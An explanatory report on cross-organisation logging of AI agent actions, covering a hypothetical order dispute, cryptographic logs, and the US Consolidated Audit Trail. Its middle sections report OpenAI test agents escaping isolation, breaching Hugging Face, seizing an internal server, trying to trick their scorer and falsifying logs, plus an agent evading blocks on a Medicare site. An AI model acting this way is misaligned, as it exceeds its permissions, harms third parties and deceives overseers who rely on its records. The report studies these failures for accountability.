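# Centralised and distributed logging of multi-agent actions: accountability across organisations

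## What has to be on record when agents from different organisations act together?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by placing orders, sending messages, changing files or making payments, with little human involvement in each step. When agents from different organisations deal with one another, a single outcome can depend on messages and decisions on several organisations' computers. Logging means recording those messages and decisions as they happen, so that people can later work out what took place and who is accountable for it. This is routine within one organisation but harder across several, because each normally records only its own side, stores the record itself and has an interest in what the record shows.

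In mid-2026, few organisations connected agents to one another by design, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that drew on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Reid and colleagues expect that to change, and they sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept a common set of rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure in an open setting, where agents and their owners join and leave freely and no body has authority over all of them.

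### The terms

The commercial agents that Reid and colleagues describe consist of a large language model (a program trained to produce text) and software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step.

The *operator* is the organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the related term "deployer" for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users. The operator and the deployer can be different organisations. A firm that rents its agent from a supplier still answers to its trading partners for what the agent does, while the supplier's computers may hold part of the record.

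NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *log* as a record of events within "an organization's systems and networks". Most logs, like this definition, cover only one organisation. The *log-keeper* is whoever stores a log, and can therefore withhold it or try to change it. An agent's operator is usually also its log-keeper. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines an *audit* as reconstructing what a system did from the surviving evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

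In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who similarly says that accountability involves establishing facts, assigning responsibility and having the means to sanction.

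In a dispute between firms, then, somebody has to establish what happened and identify which organisation must answer for it, and some person or body must be entitled to demand that answer. Logs are most directly useful for establishing what happened. They also help to identify who must answer, especially if each agent carries an identifier that links its actions to its user, developer and deployer, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But identifying an organisation in a log does not settle whether it is liable. The law article *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists who should be liable when harm occurs among the pressing questions, along with whether an AI agent may delegate work to other agents.

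Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. Their main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, holds on either definition. But an auditable system may not be accountable on Bovens's definition, because three firms could hold a flawless joint record and still have nobody with the standing to make any of them explain it.

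### An order for 500 units

In a hypothetical order, firm A's buying agent asks the agent of B, a broker, for 500 units at 12 euros each, or 6,000 euros in total. B's agent places the order with C, a supplier. C's agent ships 5,000 units and bills 60,000 euros. The unit price is right, but the quantity is ten times what A's agent requested.

When the three firms open their logs, A's has an outgoing request for 500 units. B's has an incoming request for 500 and an outgoing order for 500. C's has an incoming order for 5,000, followed by a matching shipment and invoice. Taken alone, each log suggests that the firm that kept it made no mistake, but B and C recorded different quantities for the same message. A, which has the bill, never saw that message, and C never saw A's original request. Chan and colleagues explain why this is normal. A deployer can generally see everything its agent puts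 out, while an outside service sees only the part that reaches it.

Reid and colleagues call the problem a broken attribution chain, in which nobody can join the organisations' records across the boundary between them. An opinion piece in Observer in August 2026 gives a hypothetical example, set a few years in the future. One agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent dispenses the medicine, a drone delivers it, and the patient gets the wrong drug. Each party has a record that "proves its own innocence", but none has a record of the handoff. Organisations already have a reason to avoid keeping such a record, since it would also show who was to blame.

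The entry for each message also has to contain the right fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging, for every request between agents, the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation token (the credential that shows the caller may make the request), the time and the outcome. Its sample record also has identifiers for the whole job and the parent task, which would let a reader connect A's request to B's order. But the sample has no field for the content of the request, so for this order it would show that A's agent called B's, that B's agent called C's and that both calls were completed, without showing the figures 500 and 5,000.

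Nian and colleagues make the same point about a database call whose log entry omits the query. The log has an entry for the action, but an auditor cannot recover from it what the action was. They also prove the modest result that if checking a rule requires a field missing from all the relevant entries, the log cannot show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has. Suppose C requires a manager's approval for any order above 20,000 euros, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor who reads the whole log still cannot tell whether C followed the rule.

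### Four ways the record can fail

Suppose the fields are all there. The log can still mislead, and it matters how.

**An entry is altered later.** Perhaps B's agent did send an order for 5,000, but when C's invoice arrives, an employee of B changes the outgoing figure in the database to 500. An ordinary database table keeps no trace of the edit, so Nian and colleagues count such a table as weak evidence, though it is convenient to run.

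**An entry was never written.** Perhaps B's agent sent an order for 500, got no reply and tried again with 5,000, but B's software logs only first attempts. Nobody has altered B's log, and every entry in it is true. Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as distinct stages. The gap is hard to see because the log looks the same whether the retry never happened or the software failed to record it. B's log lacks *completeness*, the property of containing every action it should.

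**An entry may have been false when it was written.** For example, C's agent might receive an order for 500, misread it as 5,000 and log the wrong number. C's staff would then defend in good faith an order for 5,000 that nobody placed. An agent may also falsify its own record. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation in July 2026 falsified their activity logs.

**Different people see different versions.** B might keep two copies of its log, showing A one with an order for 500 and C one with an order for 5,000, so that each customer concludes B is not at fault. This is called *equivocation*. Each copy is internally consistent, so A and C can catch B only by comparing what they saw.

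### What hashes and signatures prove

Most proposals for protecting logs build on hash functions and digital signatures.

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns data of any length into a short string, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, but an order for 5,000 gives a completely different hash from an order for 500. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash. So if A holds the hash of B's order to C, and B later produces the order, A can check whether it is the same order down to the last character. A can't tell from a match who wrote the order, when they wrote it or whether its contents are true. A hash is also not a copy of the order, so B still has to keep the order itself for anyone to run the check.

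Logs often use hashes in a chain, with each new entry carrying the hash of the one before. If *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, the chain is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Suppose B's order to C is entry 41. If B edits it, *h*₄₁ changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 42, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. But B can also recalculate every hash from entry 41 onwards and present a new, consistent chain. The edit can then be detected only if somebody outside B already holds *h*₄₁, or a later hash, from the original chain.

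A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature on a given text, but anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the text changes, so a valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

A signature does not show that the signed text is true. Reid and colleagues note that when a participant signs a record of its agents' actions, this "does not prove the action happened". The date in a signed entry is also only the signer's claim. And a signature binds its owner only while the key stays secret. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design in which each organisation signs a hash-linked log, states that an agent cannot later deny a logged action as long as nobody has stolen the organisation's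 signing key.

It also matters who signs the record. If C signs its own log, the signature only commits C to its own claim that B ordered 5,000 units. If B's agent signed the order and C kept the signed message, C has evidence it could not have produced alone. B may still argue that someone stole its key or that its agent malfunctioned, but it can't plausibly argue that C made up the figure.

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a record on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. The scale is useful for judging protection against later alteration, but it is a poor guide to whether a record is complete, accurate or consistent with other copies. B's log could reach the top level without the retry, and C's log could reach it with the misread quantity. Both conflicting copies of B's log could also reach it, each with valid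 signatures, and the conflict would show only when somebody compared them.

A *tamper-evident* log lets people detect later changes, while a *tamper-resistant* log makes changes hard to carry out. Under NIST's glossary definition, a *blockchain* has both properties. Each block of entries is cryptographically linked to the previous one, which makes tampering evident, and older blocks become harder to modify as new ones are added. If A found evidence that B had changed its own log, that might be enough to discredit B, but it would not recover the original entry.

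### Three places to keep the record

A, B and C could report everything to a *central log* kept by one body. They could instead keep *separate logs*, with each operator recording its own agents' actions, and link these through signatures and outside checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* uses separate logs, and the organisation that receives a request records each action it allows in its own signed log. The third option is a *shared ledger*, a single log that several parties run together. Their computers follow an agreement protocol, a set of rules for deciding which entries to add and in what order. NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) describes blockchains, which are one kind of shared ledger, as having no central repository and usually no central authority.

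| Arrangement | Who writes | Who stores | Who can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central log | A, B and C each report their own agents' actions | One body to which all three report | That body, and anyone it admits |
| Separate logs | Each firm, about its own agents | Each firm, on its own systems | Each firm reads its own log; others see what it chooses or has to disclose |
| Shared ledger | A, B and C, once the agreement protocol accepts an entry | Several or all of the firms, in matching copies | The firms in the ledger, or everyone if the ledger is public |

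A design can combine features from more than one row. For organisations that have already agreed on common rules, Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit system in which participants sign separate log segments and a shared identity system connects the segments.

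## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion pieced together from separate logs?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company kept its own logs, with no central log, shared ledger or other link between them.

The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Hugging Face could see that somebody had got in, but not who. OpenAI had the agents' records on its own machines but didn't know that they involved Hugging Face. Unlike A, B and C in the order for 500 units, who knew whom they were dealing with, the two companies first had to discover that each held part of the same record.

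### From the disclosure to the match

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system ran from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agents actually ran on two OpenAI models, mainly one that OpenAI used only for internal research.

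The rest of the sequence comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI, which operated the agents, first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

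On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on an internal server that supplied its agents with software packages. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and began shutting it down, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. The alert was triggered by a later episode in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI writes that this episode contributed nothing to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, this alert would not have gone off, and the two companies might have taken much longer to find each other.

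On 20 July OpenAI's staff went through files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials, the secret strings that give a user or program access to a system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. It added that its own investigation had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. According to Willison, OpenAI realised from the news about the credentials that the two incidents were one. OpenAI announced this the next day.

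### Three details that served as an identifier

The two companies' logs had no common identifier for each job, of the kind that would link A's request to B's order, so nobody could search both sets for one. The credentials, the hostname and the storage account linked the logs instead, although nobody had put them there for that purpose.

The credentials, hostname and storage account are not equally good evidence. An access credential is usually a long random string, so it is very unlikely to appear in two companies' records by coincidence. But two intruders can hold the same stolen credential, and OpenAI's agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. OpenAI therefore treats the matching credentials as a sign that the companies might be investigating the same incident, and the other two details as further support. The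 hostname pointed to a particular server that OpenAI ran. The agents had been leaving files in the storage account, which each company had found through its own investigation.

These details were enough to link two incidents but not individual actions. An investigator can't tell from a matching credential which of several hundred agents sent a particular request to Hugging Face's servers.

The matching details in the two companies' logs also didn't help until people compared them. The agents had been using OpenAI's package server as an improvised message board, and they posted live Hugging Face credentials there on 11 July. OpenAI therefore had one side of the match on its own server nine days before anyone made the connection. When the companies spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking about its data as a customer and had no reason to mention hostnames or stolen credentials. An identifier designed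 for matching logs would have allowed an automatic comparison, whatever the companies thought they were discussing.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its own platform logs could not have supported the whole timeline, because the agents had been working from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had set it up. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It then matched the commands in them to events on its own platform.

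Much of Hugging Face's account relies on logs that the agents happened to leave on a third party's machine. The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the agents may have taken more.

The logs were hard to read because most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the few that mattered were scattered among them. An extract from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reposted by skybrian, describes reconstruction by hand as impractical. Hugging Face used language models instead. It first tried commercial ones, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

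### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Two were from METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do, and the third, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on six days there. They read about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

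This was much closer to the agents than anything Hugging Face had, and it led to a different account. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, since the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. But the agents' reasoning suggests that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from a log of requests arriving at a server, because the log would look much the same in either case.

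The reviewers' record had gaps too. To measure them, the reviewers picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had pieces missing, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, so the reviewers could see only a little over 90% of the activity. Agents had also passed some messages through other channels. The check was possible only because two systems had recorded the same events, and a reviewer with the transcripts alone would have had little idea how much was missing.

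The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated these and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. The missing times are a serious problem when matching one organisation's log with another's, because time is the obvious way to match entries that share no identifier.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, always on a small scale as far as the team could tell. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These statements seem to conflict, though they may concern different runs or different logs. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator rights over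 the system it ran on a day earlier. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

### The terms on which the reviewers worked

OpenAI chose the review's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the reviewers. The reviewers did not look into the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. They could not query OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times. The first set they received had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they received most of the final set on the last visit.

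OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, but the reviewers are unusually open about the pressures on them. They say they worried about discouraging other AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

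The reviewers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, because nobody could have read that much text in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to notice, and it tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Their review is still the best public evidence of what the agents were doing, but it depends on OpenAI's choice of data and on an OpenAI model's reading of it.

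### Two slower cases

The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the match seem short compared with other cases from the same year. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got past repeated blocks on a website for Australian Medicare statistics and reached non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI noticed in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access, when it emailed a public mailbox that officials checked once a day. The department concerned took another five days to report the access to the national cyber security centre.

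The agent's task was to find information about public spending on medicines. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI found the incident while searching its records for cases of models misbehaving. It attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI noticed the incident sometime in August, so between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before it knew, and between 10 and 40 after.

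Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the first incidents to April, at least three months before the public disclosure. These dates don't show when Anthropic noticed the breaches or told the three organisations, so the gap can't be broken down as the Medicare delay can.

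### Would a common log have helped?

A central log or a shared ledger would probably not have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face, because either would have contained only what its participants submitted. OpenAI did not know that its agents were on Hugging Face's servers, so it would not have submitted their actions there. Hugging Face would have submitted thousands of events by an unknown intruder. Other evidence was on systems used by the Modal customer and the owner of the storage account, who were bystanders with no reason to take part.

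The agents were also acting outside their instructions, and some were looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts. A log that relies on agents or their operators to report what they do is least reliable in this situation. Automatic recording anywhere the agents could not reach would have worked better, but OpenAI could have installed that without any agreement with Hugging Face.

The longest delay in the Hugging Face case occurred even though OpenAI had records of what the agents were doing. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using the board and moving through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop, a decision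 also reported in Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package server. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance at that point. In each case, people at OpenAI had enough evidence to stop the test but did not, although a better log would have given them more.

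Better monitoring might have helped between 8 July, when the agents reached the internet again, and 19 July. OpenAI has since extended a system that automatically checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, and claims it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside reviewers did not assess this claim. People who received the alert of 27 June let the test continue, so the new rule that staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false may matter more than the new monitoring.

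Logs that the two companies could compare would have been most useful between 16 and 20 July. If Hugging Face had been able to circulate the hostname, the storage account and hashes of the stolen credentials when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had checked them against its own systems, the companies could have made the match up to four days sooner. The intrusion was already over by 16 July, so this would not have protected Hugging Face, but it might have protected OpenAI, whose agents were still running and took over part of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July.

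Better logging could also have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. OpenAI had the evidence in its own records from June but did not look for it until August, and then it sent the news to a mailbox that officials opened once a day. No logging scheme would have changed the late search or the daily mailbox check. Comparable logs could have shortened the checking in between, because the Australian agency could have compared OpenAI's account with its own record of the visit. In late September the two sides were still investigating whether the agent had also written files to an internal government server.

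## What is the case for one central log, and where does it work?

If A, B and C had all reported their messages to one trusted body as they sent and received them, they could have caught the mistake in the order for 500 units before C shipped anything. A central log is the simplest of the three arrangements to use. It works best where everyone already answers to the same authority, such as inside a single company or in some heavily regulated industries.

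### The order, reported to one body

All three firms report to the trusted body, D, in one format, and every report about this job carries the same identifier. A's agent reports a request for 500 units. B's agent reports receiving that request and then placing an order with C, and C's agent reports the order it received. D's software compares the quantity B reported ordering with the quantity in the order C reported. The check takes a fraction of a second, so D can warn all three firms of a mismatch while the goods are still in C's warehouse.

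If B's agent did order 5,000 units, D has B's own report of it, and an employee who later changes the figure in B's database doesn't change D's record. Anyone with access to D's log can settle the dispute by looking up one entry. But if B's software left out a retry, or C's agent misread the order, D has a report of 500 from B and a report of 5,000 from C. D can't tell from the two figures which firm is wrong, but it knows which message to ask for and can ask within minutes, before there is an invoice to dispute.

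Most of this depends on the firms reporting events as they happen. If they handed over their records a month later, B would have had a month to edit its own. As long as D is honest, B also can't show A and C different versions of its log, because both consult D's copy.

### Other advantages of a single log

D can put events in order by numbering the reports as they arrive. This order can be wrong, since a slow connection could delay B's report of sending until after C's report of receiving. But an arrival time proves that a report existed by then, and D can require the firms to synchronise their clocks so that the times inside the reports are comparable. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion had no such help and had to estimate when individual actions happened.

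A central log is also faster to search. An investigator who relies on separate records has to ask each firm and wait. In the US securities markets, firms get ten business days to answer a standard electronic request for trading records, according to a review by the markets' regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (*Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, 2026). The regulator then has to convert the records to one format and match them on shared fields, and sometimes there are none. Firms could also make searching faster by agreeing on a format and an identifier while keeping their own logs, but the agreement is easier to enforce when a central keeper can reject badly formed reports.

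A central log can also expose patterns that no firm could find in its own records. US rules require anyone who trades two million shares or more in a day to register with the SEC as a large trader. Suppose a customer buys 800,000 shares through each of three brokers. No broker sees more than 800,000, but anyone holding all three brokers' reports can add them up to 2.4 million. Similarly, B's agent might multiply its orders to six suppliers by ten, and each supplier would see only one large but plausible order.

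Errors are also easier to correct. If B discovers that it reported the wrong quantity, it files one correction with D, which can keep the original beside it, and B doesn't have to trace everyone who copied the entry. An auditor has one system to inspect for security and accuracy instead of dozens. A central log should also save money, since the matching happens once and investigators don't have to repeat it for every dispute.

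### Inside one company or platform

Central logging is already in use where one organisation runs the software that coordinates the agents. This software, often called the orchestration layer, hands out tasks, passes messages between agents and carries out their calls to outside tools. It can record each call that goes through it without relying on the agent to report it. AutoGLM, an agent service from the Chinese developer Z.AI, runs agents' operations on cloud computers so that every action can be replayed. Alibaba Cloud records each time someone creates, changes or retrieves an agent's credentials.

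Chan and colleagues point out that an agent may create other agents to do parts of its job, and that there are no good methods for telling when it has done so. An orchestration layer helps with this too if agents can be created only through it, because the operator then has a record of each one.

The log covers only what passes through the layer, so it could miss something like the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. The operator may also decide to keep less than it could. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can see what users send to an agent but may choose not to store it, to protect users' privacy. Google treats agent logs themselves as a target for attackers, because they can contain users' inputs and details of sensitive tool calls.

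A platform can extend this kind of logging across organisations. If A, B and C all ran their agents on a marketplace operated by D, the order from B to C would pass through D's software, so D would have the message itself and wouldn't need to weigh B's account of it against C's. If the order was for 500, C's agent misread it. This improves on collecting reports, which left that case unresolved.

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced guidance on managing the risks of agents, with input from leading AI developers. When several agents work together, the guidance makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent, including across organisational boundaries. This is sensible for the marketplace, because D sees every message and is not a party to the order.

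But the guidance assumes that there is one orchestration layer, that its operator can see into every organisation involved, and that the other organisations will trust the operator with the record. None of this holds for the original order. If each firm runs its own orchestration layer, three operators fit the rule, and it gives no reason to prefer one of them. B is closest to a coordinating role, since A's request and C's order both pass through it. But B is also one of the two firms whose records conflict, so A and C would have to trust a party to the dispute to keep the evidence.

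### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Rival firms sometimes report to one log. For example, the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders for shares and listed options across every US exchange and the brokers that use them.

For decades, regulators had to reconstruct trading from separate records. They first used paper questionnaires known as blue sheets, then moved to an electronic version in the late 1980s. Under enforcement settlements in 1996 and 2000, the industry built audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. But none of these records followed an order across the whole market, and the SEC describes combining them as slow and prone to error.

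In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of automated trading programs caught in a destabilising feedback loop, which also makes it an early case of harm from programs interacting across firms. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC ordered the CAT after the crash. The SEC published its first proposal on 26 May, less than three weeks later, so the idea was probably older than the crash. The SEC also justified the CAT more broadly, saying that trading had become fast, electronic and scattered across many venues, and that regulators needed one record of it.

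The SEC adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, to design and run the log together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

Exchanges and brokers report each time they originate, receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Both the sender and the receiver report a routed order, so each handover should appear twice. Each firm attaches its own identifier to the order. The central system links these identifiers in a chain and assigns a single identifier to the whole series, so a regulator can follow the order from start to finish. With a log like this, an investigator could trace A's request for 500 units directly to C's shipment of 5,000.

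The SEC explains in a 2026 order on the CAT's costs that regulators use the system to reconstruct market events, monitor trading and investigate suspected offences. Unlike the electronic blue sheets, the CAT includes orders that never led to a trade. These orders matter in spoofing cases, where a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give others a false idea of demand. CNA reports that the SEC has also cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged scheme of front-running, which is trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from it. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that the exchanges told the SEC in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback". The exchanges may be inclined to defend the system because they built it, but they also pay part of its costs.

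### What it costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025. After cost cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

Much of the overrun comes from the volume of trading. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. That is more than ten times the forecast, while the 2025 budget was between four and five times the estimate. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, compared with about $3.80 in the original plan. The comparison is rough because it mixes two years and leaves out what each broker spends on preparing its reports, but it suggests that a central log can cost very little per entry and still cost far more in total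 than anyone agreed to.

Some of the savings came from requiring less of the system. In December 2024, for example, the SEC relaxed the processing and storage requirements for certain options quotes and let the operator move some data more than 15 days old to cheaper storage.

### Personal data

The original design included investors' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, a trade body, argued that collecting this data violated the right to privacy under the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution. SIFMA, a larger securities trade body, also lists privacy and data risks among its long-standing complaints in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

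The SEC made concessions in stages. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it also dropped the requirement to collect the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the US. In January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete the customer details they already held.

The CAT now uses a code for each customer, so a regulator can follow one customer's orders across several brokers without knowing who the customer is. To get the name, the regulator has to ask a broker. This mixed arrangement keeps the actions in one central log and the identities in the brokers' own records. A log for agents could use the same division. To catch the mistake in the order for 500 units, D needed to match messages between firms but did not need to know which of B's employees had set the agent to work.

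### Who pays, and who decides

In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula for dividing the CAT's costs between brokers and the bodies that run it. The American Securities Association challenged the formula, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. The exchanges and FINRA kept the CAT running with reserves they had collected under the same formula. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected to this in a petition to the SEC, which replied that it would consider limits on reserves as part of its wider review.

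Meanwhile, the exchanges and FINRA had filed a replacement formula in September 2025, according to the SEC's order on the new model. The SEC approved the formula on 16 March 2026. It charges one third of the fees to the exchanges and FINRA, one third to buyers' brokers and one third to sellers' brokers. The operators can't bill brokers under it after March 2028. Opponents had returned to the Eleventh Circuit by 24 March 2026. A separate class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the CAT at all, and in February 2026 the court agreed to keep it on hold until 15 July.

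Brokers therefore bear two-thirds of the fees but have no vote on the committee that runs the CAT. The 26 exchanges and FINRA have one vote each. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. In theory, a central log gives the public one body to hold to a standard. For the CAT, that body was a committee of competitors, and the regulator that ordered the log did not have to fund it.

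On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to address inefficiencies in how it is governed and funded, according to the press notice carried by Newsfile (2026). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC would repeal Rule 613 and that a new rule would require exchanges and brokers to send substantially the same information to the SEC or a body it designates. The SEC would pay its costs from money appropriated by Congress. It concluded that it still needs the log, but that divided ownership has made the system hard to administer.

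This is milder than what the CAT's fiercest critics wanted. CNA notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which the SEC's chairman Paul Atkins contributed, had called for abolishing it. The SEC has only made a proposal, so the existing reporting rules remain in force for now.

### What made it possible

The SEC has authority over every firm that reports to the CAT. Federal law lets it demand their records, and it has used its powers at each stage, from the settlements behind the earlier audit trails to Rule 613. The class action in Texas shows that this authority can be challenged, but the competing firms still have at least one regulator whose orders they all normally obey.

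Exchanges and brokers also have to register, and each exchange must enforce the rules on its own members. Registration therefore provides a list of the firms that should be reporting, so someone can notice if a broker sends nothing. Regulators can then put pressure on the broker because it needs to stay registered.

The events are also fairly standard. A share order has a few fixed fields, such as the security, the price and the quantity, and only a few things can happen to it. Less uniform dealings seem to have been harder to record. The SEC has revised the requirements for spoken dealing on exchange floors and for electronic requests for quotes that nobody can act on immediately. Many messages between agents, such as offers and clarifications, are closer to this kind of negotiation than to a share order.

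Finally, the firms have a legal duty to report. Without one, B would have a reason to stay silent whenever a truthful report might cost it money. The nearest equivalents for AI systems are weaker. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but no central body will receive the logs. In 2026 China's internet regulator called for a central platform for registering agents, which could supply the list of members but not the record of their actions.

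An AI agent that trades shares through a US broker already falls under the CAT, because the broker has to report the order whether a person or a program decided on it. A, B and C trade in ordinary goods, and no regulator requires such reports from them. They could instead sign a contract that names D as the keeper of the log, fixes a format and makes payment conditional on prompt reports. This might well be enough for three firms that deal with one another regularly, but the contract would not bind the next supplier that B's agent finds.

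## Why is a central log authority hard to justify in open settings?

B's agent may next find a supplier in another country that has never heard of D, the body that keeps the central log. Somebody would have to require that supplier to report its side of the record to D, and it isn't obvious who could. Most objections to a central log come from situations like this, and they weaken as the setting becomes less open.

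### Degrees of openness

A setting can be open in several ways, which don't always occur together. One is open membership. Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* discusses how to coordinate software from organisations that know little about one another. It distinguishes explicit groups, which have a membership list, from implicit groups, which anyone can enter by following the rules. If nobody knows the full membership of an implicit group, a log-keeper cannot tell whose reports are missing.

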